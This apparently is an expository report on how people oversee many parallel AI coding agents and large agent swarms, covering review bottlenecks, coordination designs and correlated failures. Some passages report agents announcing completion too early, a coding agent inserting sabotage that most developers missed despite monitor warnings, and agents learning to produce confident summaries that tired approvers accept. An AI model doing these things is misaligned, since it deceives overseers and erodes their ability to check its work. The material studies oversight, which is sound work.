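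This limits how much a supervisor gains from agents that can work alone for longer. Suppose an agent works for 30 minutes and its result takes 10 minutes to review, which gives a fan-out of four. If a better agent works for 60 minutes but produces twice as much to review, the fan-out is still four. Olsen and Goodrich gave a similar warning about robots that can work alone for longer but take more effort to instruct. If an automatic test cuts the review of the 30-minute job to 2 minutes, the fan-out rises to 16, as long as the test catches the errors the supervisor would have found.

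## One developer and several coding agents: the ParallelPilot study

In June 2026, Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers, who did almost half of their coding with several agents at once. Most ran two to four sessions, usually three. Their personal maximums ranged from three to eight, except for one developer who had run 20.

All 14 participants said keeping up took real effort. They forgot what they had asked each agent to do, and they often didn't notice when an agent hit an error or stopped to ask a question. One described returning to a session and finding it stuck. Unnoticed problems also caused most of the waiting in Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment.

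### Five practices and a tool

Long and colleagues sorted the developers' habits into five practices and built a tool, ParallelPilot, that supports all five. It runs alongside the developer's usual coding agents.

| Practice | What developers already did | What ParallelPilot adds |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Split large goals into small tasks and wrote down what each agent needed to know | A proposed plan that shows which tasks depend on each other |
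| Isolating | Kept agents out of each other's files | A warning when two tasks would change the same file, and a separate directory for each agent |
| Logging | Kept text files of decisions, attempts and remaining work | Automatic records at three levels of detail |
| Observing | Arranged windows so that one glance covered several sessions | A dashboard with a card for each task |
| Triaging | Looked for finished work, questions, errors and unusual delays | A blinking card with a one-line reason when an agent needs help |

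When coding agents change the same code, the conflicts can cancel the benefit of running them in parallel. One developer found that reconciling overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks one after another would have. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), background sessions in Claude Code normally work in separate copies of the code, but members of an agent team don't, so someone has to divide the files among them.

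ParallelPilot's planner treats two tasks as unable to run in parallel if one may need the other's output or both may change the same file. In the paper's worked example, three agents complete five tasks in two rounds. Adding a fourth agent wouldn't reduce the number of rounds, because some tasks have to wait for others.

The dashboard updates about every 2.5 seconds. When an agent reports that it has finished, the dashboard prompts the developer to check the result and moves the task to the "Done" column only after the developer accepts it. The dashboard doesn't check the work itself.

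### Faster work in a 20-minute test

In August 2026, Long and colleagues tested the tool on 16 developers from the same company. All but one described themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced at running agents in parallel. Each developer worked on two small apps, one with ParallelPilot and one without, and the order varied. They had 20 minutes per app to complete six tickets, each a short description of a change to make. Two tickets affected the same file, and another two had to fit together. Without the tool, participants could still open several sessions, plan with an agent and keep notes.

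| Average result | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets finished, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets finished per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| "I noticed when agents finished or needed me" (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Felt in control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Interventions redirected the agent (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

Developers finished 63% more tickets per minute with ParallelPilot. The real difference may be larger, because 14 of the 16 finished all six tickets with it and had nothing left to do. Six of the eight who used it first also said they applied what they had learned when they worked without it.

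Other features of the experiment favoured the tool. Participants watched a five-minute video about the five practices before using ParallelPilot, and a model drafted their plans. The experiment tested these together with the dashboard, so it can't show how much the dashboard alone contributed. Participants who reported bigger improvements in planning and coordination also tended to gain more speed. Those who reported bigger improvements in monitoring felt more efficient, but their measured output didn't rise significantly more than other people's. With 16 people this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the plan mattered more than the alerts.

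### Noticing a problem and fixing it

The last two rows of the table show no statistically significant improvement, though a sample this small could miss a modest one. Developers became much better at noticing when an agent needed them, but felt hardly more able to fix the problem.

A blinking card can show that an agent is stuck, but the developer still has to find out why. An agent that keeps working on the wrong approach may not trigger a card. When Long and colleagues asked which set-up made the agents' output easier to verify, nine participants saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose the set-up without it.

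The tool also took over bookkeeping that had helped some participants. Checking each session by hand had reminded them what the agent was doing and how far it had got. With the dashboard they checked by hand less often, and one said they ended up "not thinking as hard".

The experiment left out much of a developer's usual checking, since participants didn't have to review code or merge the agents' changes into a shared version. The researchers confirmed that each finished ticket matched a change in the code, but didn't measure how well participants had verified the change. The gain in speed therefore applies only to producing changes, which still need review.

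### Fan-out for coding agents

Fan-out is the time an agent can work alone divided by the time a visit takes, plus one. If a coding agent works for 20 minutes and then asks a question that takes 2 minutes to answer, the fan-out is 20/2 + 1, or 11 agents. If it instead hands over a result that takes 15 minutes to review, the fan-out is 20/15 + 1, or about 2.3.

Both figures fall when the developer is slow to notice that an agent has stopped, but by very different amounts. Suppose the developer takes 5 minutes to notice. Cummings and Mitchell's correction adds those 5 minutes to the length of the visit.

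| What the agent needs | Developer's time | Fan-out if noticed after 5 minutes | Fan-out if noticed at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer to a question | 2 minutes | 3.9 | 11 |
| A review of its result | 15 minutes | 2.0 | 2.3 |

A dashboard that removes the wait almost triples the number of agents one developer can supervise in the first case but makes little difference in the second. Participants in the ParallelPilot experiment answered questions but did no reviews, so they worked under the conditions where a dashboard helps most.

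Most real jobs involve both. If an agent works for 40 minutes in total, asks one question halfway and needs a review at the end, it takes 17 minutes of the developer's time, and the fan-out is about 3.4. That is close to the three sessions that most of the interviewed developers ran, but the times are invented, so the match could be a coincidence.

Frequent questions can also limit how many agents a developer can supervise. If an agent works for 5 minutes between questions and each takes 2 minutes to answer, the fan-out is 3.5, even if the developer notices every question immediately. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* compares three sessions like this to three colleagues interrupting at the same time. As agents need less help during a task, reviewing their work takes up a larger share of the developer's time.

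An agent's published "time horizon" is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes in half its attempts. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, point out that this isn't how long the agent can safely go unattended. An agent with an eight-hour horizon may finish an eight-hour task much sooner than a person would, and it would fail about half of such tasks.

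Coding agents also differ from robots in that they do not have to sit idle until someone checks their work. The developer can give an agent a new task and leave the finished one in a queue. Ten agents that each produce a result every 20 minutes would produce 30 an hour, which would take seven and a half hours to review at 15 minutes each. A developer can therefore run more agents than fan-out allows, but then unreviewed work piles up or the developer accepts it with less checking.

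### What happened to review at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company where this seems to have happened. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) merged per engineer. The study followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, by which time output per developer had roughly doubled.

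The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, partly because more people were writing code. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The company handled the extra reviewing mainly with automated reviews.

| Share of pull requests that received | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
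| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The share of pull requests with commented reviews fell from 39% to 21%, but because the total had tripled, their number grew by a factor of about 1.7. There were also 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each person did only slightly more commented reviews on average. He and colleagues also found that the median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while approving roughly twice as many without comment as before. People seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review, and most of the extra work received a lighter check or an automated one.

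The lighter checking didn't cause an obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps much of the earlier review caught few serious errors. But these measures would miss faults that appear later and code that is hard to maintain, so they don't show that the lost review was unnecessary.

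The company was unusually keen on AI and didn't limit spending on the tools, so other companies may see smaller effects. The study supports the idea that checking becomes the bottleneck, but it doesn't show at what number of agents this happens, because it didn't measure how many each developer ran at once.

### From two agents to a dozen

A developer's limit on parallel agents can change quickly. In *How Agents Work With Parallel Agents*, Duthu (2026) describes keeping to two agents in March 2026 because a third was too much to follow. Eleven weeks later, Duthu was sometimes running a dozen and felt less frazzled than before.

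Duthu gives two reasons. The agents had become better at completing a task alone, and a new screen in Claude Code showed which sessions were waiting for a person. On a normal day, Duthu has at least ten sessions open, and most go from instruction to proposed change without help. More than two rarely need attention in the same five minutes. This is plausible, because if 12 independent sessions each needed help 5% of the time, three or more would need it at once only about 2% of the time.

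Duthu also had trouble finding old sessions, a problem that basic fan-out calculations can easily leave out. When a reviewer's comments arrived days later, the session for that work could be in any of forty terminal tabs, and finding it sometimes took hours. Duthu now names the sessions and keeps each one pinned until its change is in use.

As Duthu's output grew, the bottleneck moved to the colleagues who reviewed it. If 12 agents alternated between 20 minutes of work and 15 minutes of review, they would keep about five reviewers busy. Duthu's sessions are far less demanding. Over three weeks, Duthu closed about thirty backlog issues, many of them small, or about two per working day on top of other work. The number of open sessions is therefore a poor guide to how much work gets finished.

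Duthu suspects some of the backlog may not have been worth a reviewer's time, but thinks the team is faster overall. This is one person's judgement, and Duthu's employer, Mergify, sells tools for managing pull requests, so it benefits from the idea that review is the bottleneck. However, the figures from He and colleagues also suggest that it is.

### How many agents people run elsewhere

OpenAI's figures suggest that even heavy users usually run only a few agents at once. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. That averages about three agents per person if the agents run only during office hours, and about one if they run day and night. The number of researchers who run four or more at once is rising, but the agent count includes subagents that other agents started.

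OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by June 2026, employees at the 99th percentile of daily users regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work a day. That is equivalent to seven or eight agents running throughout an eight-hour day, or two or three running around the clock. These are averages, so the number running at busy moments could be much higher.

These researchers still have to supervise longer tasks. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one intervention.

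Public code repositories seem to show far more parallel work. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) found that 79.4% of 33,596 pull requests by agents were open at the same time as another agent's. But a pull request stays open until someone merges or closes it, so two agents that worked on different days can have overlapping pull requests if the first is still waiting for review.

### How developers save time on checking

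Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The developers set limits for their agents in advance, planned the work with them and reviewed the results. They rarely watched an agent while it worked, probably because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. Agents have since taken on longer jobs, so live monitoring may matter more now.

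The developers talked most about reviewing finished work. They found agents' code harder to understand than their own, and each correction could mean rereading all of it because the agent might have changed something else. If the agent in the earlier example spends 5 more minutes on a correction and the developer repeats the 15-minute review, the agent has worked alone for 25 minutes in total and the developer has spent 30 minutes checking. The fan-out falls from 2.3 to 1.8, so the developer can no longer keep two agents fully busy.

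Dhanorkar and colleagues describe how developers save time by judging the work from the agent's plan, accepting passing tests as proof that the code is right, or skimming the output for anything odd. In unfamiliar areas, developers sometimes simply trust the agent. One participant, however, read every line of code for serious projects because colleagues would rely on them to know how it worked.

The researchers see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to the workload, which seems fair. But a plan shows only what the agent intended to do, and a developer who skims can miss a great deal. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted, most commonly because they had barely reviewed the code. Even when a monitor gave an explicit warning, 56% accepted the malicious code.

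### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agent systems push people out of oversight and gradually make them worse at it. They build on psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared for the rare cases in which they have to step in.

Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make this worse. If a company trains agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve any confident summary, the agents learn to produce confident summaries. Later users then have even less reason to look closely.

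Their position paper draws on research about other kinds of automation and AI use, and on developers' own reports. The comments from ParallelPilot users fit its argument, but two 20-minute sessions can't show a loss of skill. The growth in approvals without comment at He and colleagues' company also fits, though the extra workload alone could explain it.

One reply is that developers can reduce how much they need to review. A participant in the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues argued that people should take full responsibility for the tests, because nobody would need to read the code if the tests captured exactly what the product should do.

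Planning can save review time too. Developers in the same interviews agreed on a design with the agent before it wrote any code, because a plan is easier to change than finished work. They also split large tasks into small pieces they could test separately. These habits raise fan-out only if they make the results easier to check or prevent mistakes that would require a second review.

This reply is fairly convincing for work with a clear right answer, such as converting files, and it applies better to coding than to many other jobs. Zhu and Cai note that a coding agent with tests and a record of its changes may be easier to verify than a more capable agent that operates an online account through the screen. But someone still has to check the tests, which saves time only if the tests are quicker to understand than the code. Some coding requests, such as making a web page clearer, also have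 no obvious test.

Mitchell and colleagues say better tools are necessary but not enough, because people still need the skill and attention to use them. They recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI, take breaks and rotate between duties. They would also separate the person who approves the work from the person who benefits when it is approved. A developer who runs several agents alone both wants the tickets finished and decides whether the results are good enough. Duthu's team avoids this by having another person review every pull request, but this takes up colleagues' time, which the extra agents have already made scarce.

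## Hundreds of agents that talk to each other: large coordinated runs

A developer with ten agents usually writes ten sets of instructions and reviews ten results. In some much larger runs, agents do most of the instructing and reviewing, and a person writes one brief or talks to one agent. In January 2026, Cursor described a run in which several hundred agents built a web browser. That September, Anthropic announced a search of DNA databases by about 950 agents. Most of what the public knows about both runs comes from the companies.

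Runs of this size are unusual. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* cites a study from late 2025 in which 68% of agents in production use took at most ten steps before a person intervened. But people now use large runs for real work as well as experiments. The same article reports that 64 instances of Claude Fable 5 did most of the work of rewriting Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, in another programming language. They wrote over a million lines of code in 11 days, for about $165,000.

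### How Cursor organised its agents

Cursor tried several arrangements for the browser before it settled on one. Lin, in *Towards self-driving codebases*, explains what went wrong with each.

| Arrangement | Who assigned the work | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Separate agents | A person started each agent, following a plan of which tasks depended on which | The agents couldn't communicate, and the results were not much better than one agent's |
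| Equal agents | Each agent chose a task from a shared file | They waited for the file and avoided hard problems |
| Planner, executor, workers and judge | The executor followed the planner's plan and gave tasks to workers | The slowest worker held up the rest, and the plan couldn't adapt quickly |
| Executor and workers | The executor planned and assigned everything | It stopped starting agents, did the work itself and announced completion too early |
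| Tree of planners, with workers | A root planner and the sub-planners below it | Planners sometimes built the same thing twice or undid each other's changes |

Lin thinks the executor in the fourth arrangement had too many jobs. It had to plan, research, start workers, check on them, review code, combine their changes and decide when the project was finished. Like a human supervisor, an agent that manages other agents apparently has a limited span of control.

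In the final arrangement, the root planner is responsible for everything the person asked for but writes no code. It can hand part of the project to a sub-planner, which can create more sub-planners. Each worker takes one task and works in its own copy of the code, without contacting other workers or knowing about the wider project. When it finishes, it writes one handoff note to the planner that requested the task, describing what it did and any concerns, discoveries and departures from the plan.

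The hundreds of agents therefore hardly talked to each other directly. Instructions went down the tree and notes came back up. Otherwise, agents learned about each other's work from the shared code.

The browser run lasted about a week. At its peak, the agents made about 1,000 commits (saved changes to the code) an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. Lin says the run needed no intervention once it had started, and nobody could have read the changes as they arrived. Instead, the team kept timestamped logs of every message, action and command output. People could replay a session or use Cursor itself to search the logs for patterns.

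This worked well for common problems, because a serious fault tended to recur across many agents. For example, the team noticed that many agents were interfering with each other by running the same command to restore files. A mistake that only one agent makes would be harder to find this way.

### What went wrong with the browser

Cursor tried to check all the work before accepting it, but this slowed the agents too much. Hundreds of workers had to wait for one agent, the integrator, which was responsible for quality and for combining their changes. Cursor also required every change to be free of errors, so a single typo could bring many agents to the same spot, where they got in each other's way trying to fix it. Cursor dropped both the integrator and the rule, and accepted a small number of errors, which other agents usually fixed soon afterwards.

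Some of the larger problems came from the team's instructions. The team told the agents to implement the published browser specifications, and the agents spent effort on features that few people use. The instructions didn't mention speed at first, so the agents neglected it until the team added explicit requirements and time limits. The first version also had a structure that couldn't grow into a full browser, which Lin blames on the initial specification. One agent would probably have made the same mistakes, but hundreds produced far more code from the flawed instructions.

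### The search of DNA databases

*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's search worked. The team gave Claude one brief, to find new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Claude searched a database of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins. One agent planned and carried out each task while a second reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks as they went.

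The search took 21.5 hours. The count of about 950 agents includes every session in that time, so far fewer may have been running at once. The agents used 215.6 million tokens in total, which would take a person about 12,000 hours to read, and people received 19 reports.

The main finding came from a side investigation. An agent was reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme when it noticed a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems, searched the scientific literature and filed a report. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind a well-known method of gene editing. Anthropic's scientists then showed in laboratory tests that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs. When Anthropic announced the finding, it had not shown that the enzyme was active and did not know what the system does.

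Nineteen reports were enough because most of what a search examines leads nowhere and doesn't need to be read. Building a browser is different because each worker's code can end up in the product, and any of it may be wrong. People who supervise a search can check the 19 reports, but they won't learn about a promising enzyme that the agents examined but didn't report.

### The dispute over human guidance

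Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the discovery as made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), an unsigned article, compares this with the company's other statements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". The company's technical report describes a search without human intervention, then a second phase in which the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code.

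These statements are compatible if "the discovery" means the moment when an agent noticed the repeats. But the announcement also described the scientists as involved only in the first prompt and the laboratory work, which leaves out the analysis they directed. People also guided the agents through the brief, by choosing the type of enzyme and the database. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues cite session transcripts in their technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, as evidence that Claude spotted the repeats by examining the DNA directly.

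Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The team hadn't published its findings, but Bot Mutiny reports that the researchers had shared unpublished information with Claude while using it to write code and draft papers. Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on this information. Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team had no access to them.

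How Claude found the enzymes is a separate question from whether the Copenhagen team knew about them first. An agent that searches published papers can't find out what specialists know but haven't published. The transcripts could show whether anyone intervened during the 21.5 hours, but not what the people who wrote the brief already knew or suspected.

### One command and a longer chain

In both runs, giving the command took O(1) effort, meaning that more agents would not have required more instructions. The same is true when an operator sends a robot swarm to search a region.

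A swarm operator can broadcast a direction to every robot, and the display can show positions that the robots measured. But in Cursor's tree, each planner interprets the command before passing part of it on, and reports come back through the same planners.

If each planner directs ten agents, ten workers need one planner between them and the person, 100 need two levels of planners, and 1,000 need three. The number of levels grows by one each time the number of workers grows tenfold, which computer scientists write as O(log *n*). Because it grows so slowly, one person can start a very large run. But at every level, a model decides how to divide the goal among the agents below it and what to report back up.

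A correction has to pass down the same chain. Cursor's workers report only when they finish, so a worker that has already started may complete its task under the old plan.

### What the messages carry

Swarm robots can average the headings they receive, which limits the effect of any one error. If nine robots are heading north and one is heading east, their average heading is less than 10 degrees east of north.

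Software agents can't average the claims, plans and instructions they send each other. If one agent reports that prices include tax and another reports that they don't, a third has to choose one and may then write a lot of code based on that choice.

Language can also spread corrections, because a message can include reasons and evidence. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that was building a set of computer security exercises. A sub-agent found a mathematical requirement for an attack on digital signatures. The main agent used this to correct its method, and the finished work passed every check. When the coding agent worked alone, it failed the task.

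Agents also influence each other through what they leave behind. In Cursor's later experiments, agents maintained a shared folder of lessons, and every new agent received the folder's index page when it started. Lin, in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, compares this to ants and termites, which coordinate by changing their surroundings. The index page can save every later agent some work, but it could also mislead them all if a lesson on it is false.

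### How a wrong assumption spreads

In a cascading failure, one agent's failure spreads to others through messages or shared work. The invented example below starts with one sentence in a plan for an online shop.

1. The planner reads an old document and writes in its plan that the prices in the shop's database exclude tax. In fact, they include tax at 20%.
2. Ten workers receive the plan. One writes the checkout page, which adds 20% to the price of a £120 coat and charges £144. Another writes the refund page, which pays back £144.
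3. Each worker writes tests based on the plan. The checkout test expects £144, so it passes.
4. The workers report that they have finished and that their tests pass. None of them questions the tax rule, because it came from the planner.
5. The planner combines the work. The checkout and refund pages agree with each other, so the combined tests pass too.
6. More workers build discounts and sales reports on top of this code. When a customer complains, somebody has to correct all of it.

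By step 5, the planner has ten reports of success. All ten workers relied on the same sentence, which nobody compared with a real receipt, but their reports look like ten separate confirmations. The person at the top may see only that every test passed.

A disagreement between agents is easier to detect. In one of the runs that Li and colleagues studied, one sub-agent wrote a function that returned a file's permissions as a number, while another wrote tests that expected text such as "755". Mismatches like this caused nine failures the first time the main agent tested everything together. Giving every sub-agent the same detailed plan prevents such conflicts, but then no conflict will reveal a mistake in the plan itself.

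Errors can also spread without messages. In another run, two sub-agents used the same temporary folder for their test files. One replaced the other's files, and the agent whose files were replaced unknowingly carried on with the wrong ones. The agents in that run had separate tasks and no reason to contact each other.

Simple arithmetic shows why plans deserve particular attention. Suppose one root planner directs ten sub-planners, each of which directs ten workers. Suppose also that each of these 111 agents has a 1% chance of making a serious mistake, and that every agent below it adopts the mistake.

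| Level | Agents | Average number of mistakes | Workers' results each mistake spoils | Average number of spoiled results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root planner | 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 1 |
| Sub-planners | 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| Workers | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On average, each level spoils one of the 100 results. The root planner rarely makes a mistake, but a single one ruins the whole run. Someone who reliably catches mistakes would save as much work on average by checking the root plan as by checking all 100 workers for mistakes of their own. Real workers sometimes notice that a plan is wrong, so a bad plan is less dangerous than in this example. Even so, a person with time to read only one document should probably read the root plan.

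### Cursor's old and new systems on the same task

In July 2026, Cursor published a comparison of its earlier system with a revised one. Both had to build a version of SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual, without internet access or the original code. Cursor graded the results with millions of database queries that the agents did not know about. It tried four combinations of models and gave both systems the same models and time.

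After four hours, the new system passed 73% to 85% of the queries, depending on the models, and the old one passed 11% to 77%. Every version of the new system later reached 100%. The difference in behaviour was largest when all the agents ran on Grok 4.5.

| With Grok 4.5 | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Commits in the first two hours | 68,000 | About 1,000 |
| Conflicts between changes | Over 70,000 before Cursor paused the run | Under 1,000 in four hours |
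| Conflicts in the worst-affected file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate packages of code | 54, including three for SQL | 9 |

Someone who watched only the number of commits would have thought the old system was about 70 times as productive. The number of conflicts showed that the agents were mostly interfering with each other. Conflicts are a good summary measure here because they mean much the same thing whatever each agent's task is.

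The results also weaken two of Cursor's earlier claims. In January, Lin wrote that workers could handle conflicts themselves. By July, Lin had found that workers are bad at resolving them and usually overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own. Lin had also described the error rate in the browser project as small and steady, but conflicts in the old Grok run kept accelerating until Cursor paused it. A system that is stable with one model and project may therefore be unstable with another.

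The new system made planners responsible for design decisions and barred two of them from deciding the same question. It gave conflicts to an agent that had no stake in either change. Some reviewers saw a worker's full transcript, some saw only the output, and some saw only the code as a whole. Lin suspects that these overlapping reviews contributed a lot, but Cursor changed many things at once, so the test can't show which changes mattered.

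Two programs that pass the same tests can differ in how easy they are to supervise. With Claude Fable 5 as planner, both systems eventually passed every query, but the old one needed 64,305 lines of code and the new one 9,908. Anyone trying to understand the old system's program would have over six times as much code to read.

### Sub-agents compared with a single agent

In a larger controlled test, Li and colleagues gave 354 programming tasks to three coding agents, once with sub-agents available and once without. The model, instructions and time limit stayed the same. When sub-agents were available, the main agent decided whether to use them, how many to start and what each should do.

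| Tasks completed | Bug fixes (of 100): alone | Bug fixes: with sub-agents | Longest projects (of 28): alone | Longest projects: with sub-agents | All tasks (of 354): alone | All tasks: with sub-agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 71 | 71 | 6 | 7 | 146 | 154 |
| Claude Code | 83 | 59 | 2 | 6 | 164 | 122 |
| Kimi Code | 77 | 59 | 7 | 7 | 155 | 136 |

Sub-agents did the most harm on the bug fixes, which were small and hard to divide. They may have helped on the longest projects, although four extra successes out of 28 is weak evidence. The overall declines for Claude Code and Kimi Code were statistically significant, while the gain for Codex was not. Runs with sub-agents used 1.4 to 3.3 times as many tokens and usually took longer.

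Li and colleagues then read all 1,062 runs in which sub-agents were available. They found 804 coordination problems in 650 of those runs, some of which still succeeded. In a third of the problems, agents interfered with each other's files or surroundings. In another 35%, the main agent used up its time or other resources on too many sub-agents, or sub-agents stopped before they had finished. A longer time limit would probably have prevented some of these.

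In one such case, Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild a program for processing DNA sequences. After 17.5 minutes, the main agent divided 22 commands among 20 sub-agents and prepared to wait up to two hours for them. Only two reported back before time ran out. The main agent never combined or tested the work, and the program passed 92 of 440 tests. Most of the sub-agents had done nothing wrong, but the main agent's mistake about the time limit wasted much of their work.

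Only 9% of the problems involved missing or lost information, such as incomplete instructions or an agent announcing completion without checking everything. Earlier studies, including Cemri and colleagues' *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), had also looked at misunderstandings and lost information between agents. The low share may mean that false assumptions rarely spread in such runs, but a study of coordination problems could easily miss an assumption that all the agents share, because they coordinate smoothly. These runs were also much shorter than Cursor's week-long project, so the agents had less time to build on a mistake.

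Neither test compares separate agents, a team with a manager, and a team of equals under the same conditions. Cursor tried all three while building its browser, but it also changed the models and instructions. Its experience suggests that a team with managers works better, but it doesn't show how much faster errors spread in one arrangement than in another.

### Seeing who relied on whose work

To deal with the tax mistake in the online shop, a supervisor would need to know which agents had relied on the planner's rule. A list of finished tasks doesn't show this, so a more useful display would list the statements that agents had used and where each one came from.

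| Statement | Source | Agents that relied on it | Checked against something outside the run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored prices exclude tax | The planner, from an old document | All ten workers, then those building discounts and sales reports | No |
| Customers have 30 days to return goods | The shop's published terms | The refund worker | Yes |
| The payment service accepts euros | A test payment by the checkout worker | The checkout and refund workers | Yes |

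The supervisor would start with the first statement, because many agents depend on it and nobody has checked it. Comparing it with one real receipt would reveal the mistake. The same row would then show whose work needs correcting.

Cursor's new system has part of this. Agents record design decisions in shared documents, and code that depends on a decision includes a reference to the document. The compiler, which turns code into something a computer can run, checks that the reference is valid. When planners contradict each other, another agent resolves the conflict in the documents, and the references show which code has to change.

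These references cover only the decisions that agents write down. The records of opened files that Pilditch and colleagues used can fill some of the gaps, but they don't show whether an agent relied on what it read. Agents could also list their assumptions in their handoff notes, but they may leave out any that seem too obvious to mention, as the tax rule would have. It would probably be better for the planner to name a source for each rule in its plan, so that a person or another agent can check the rules before any worker starts.

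## Many agents on one model: errors that occur together

A false sentence in a plan can spread from agent to agent through messages. Agents can also make errors at the same time without any contact, because they depend on the same model and servers. This happened with Anthropic's Claude models in August and September 2025, when three separate faults made their answers worse.

The most widespread was a routing error that sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a different input length. According to the company's account, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, and about 30% of Claude Code users ran into it at some point. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. Meanwhile, a wrong server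 setting corrupted some output from three Claude models, and a compiler bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

The Sonnet 4 problem lasted from 5 August to 4 September, according to a notice quoted in *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025). Anthropic was slow to recognise it because each fault caused different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. Its tests also did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read.

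Once a conversation had reached the wrong server, its later requests tended to go there too. In the worst hour, a supervisor running 100 agents on Sonnet 4 might therefore have had about 16 that kept getting poor answers while the other 84 worked normally. The supervisor could easily have mistaken this one fault for 16 unrelated ones.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced weeks of complaints about the coding agent to three changes.

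| Date | Change | Effect | Undone or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Lower default reasoning effort, to make the agent faster | Users found the agent less intelligent | 7 April |
| 26 March | Deletion of old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | A bug repeated the deletion at every turn, so agents became forgetful and repetitive | 10 April |
| 16 April | An instruction to write more briefly | Coding quality fell, by 3% on one test | 20 April |

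The deletion bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments at Anthropic helped hide it. Finding the cause took more than a week.

This bug affected the agents that had gone longest without attention. Someone running a dozen agents probably has more of these than someone running one, and would have seen several unrelated tasks go badly. They might have blamed the tasks or their own instructions. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's early messages also implied that users were largely to blame.

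### Common-cause failure

A common-cause failure appears in many agents at once because they share a component, such as a model. Keeping the agents apart doesn't prevent it. For example, giving each agent its own copy of the code stops them from overwriting each other's work, but they all still have the same weakness.

Swarm designers usually count on robots failing independently. If each of 100 robots has a 1% chance of failing during a mission, the swarm loses one robot on average and loses more than five in fewer than one mission in a thousand. If the only danger is instead a shared fault with a 1% chance of stopping all 100, the average loss is still one robot per mission, but the whole swarm fails in one mission in a hundred.

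Robots can fail together too, because a bug in their shared program or a failing radio network, as at Fort Campbell, can affect the whole swarm. But software agents have no motors or batteries that fail one at a time, so shared components probably cause a larger proportion of their failures.

### Averages and votes

Averaging works well only when errors are mostly unrelated. The correlation between two errors, ρ, is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they always match. Take *n* errors, each with variance σ², and the same correlation ρ between every pair. The variance of their sum is nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ², where the second term comes from the pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of their average:

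σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

| Number of errors averaged | Variance if ρ = 0 | Variance if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1σ² | 0.37σ² |
| 100 | 0.01σ² | 0.307σ² |
| 1,000 | 0.001σ² | 0.3007σ² |

When agents' errors are independent, using ten times as many agents divides the variance of their average error by ten. But if the errors have a correlation of 0.3, that variance never falls below 0.3σ², where σ² is the variance of a single agent's error, however many agents contribute. The average of a hundred such agents is about as precise as the average of 3.3 independent ones.

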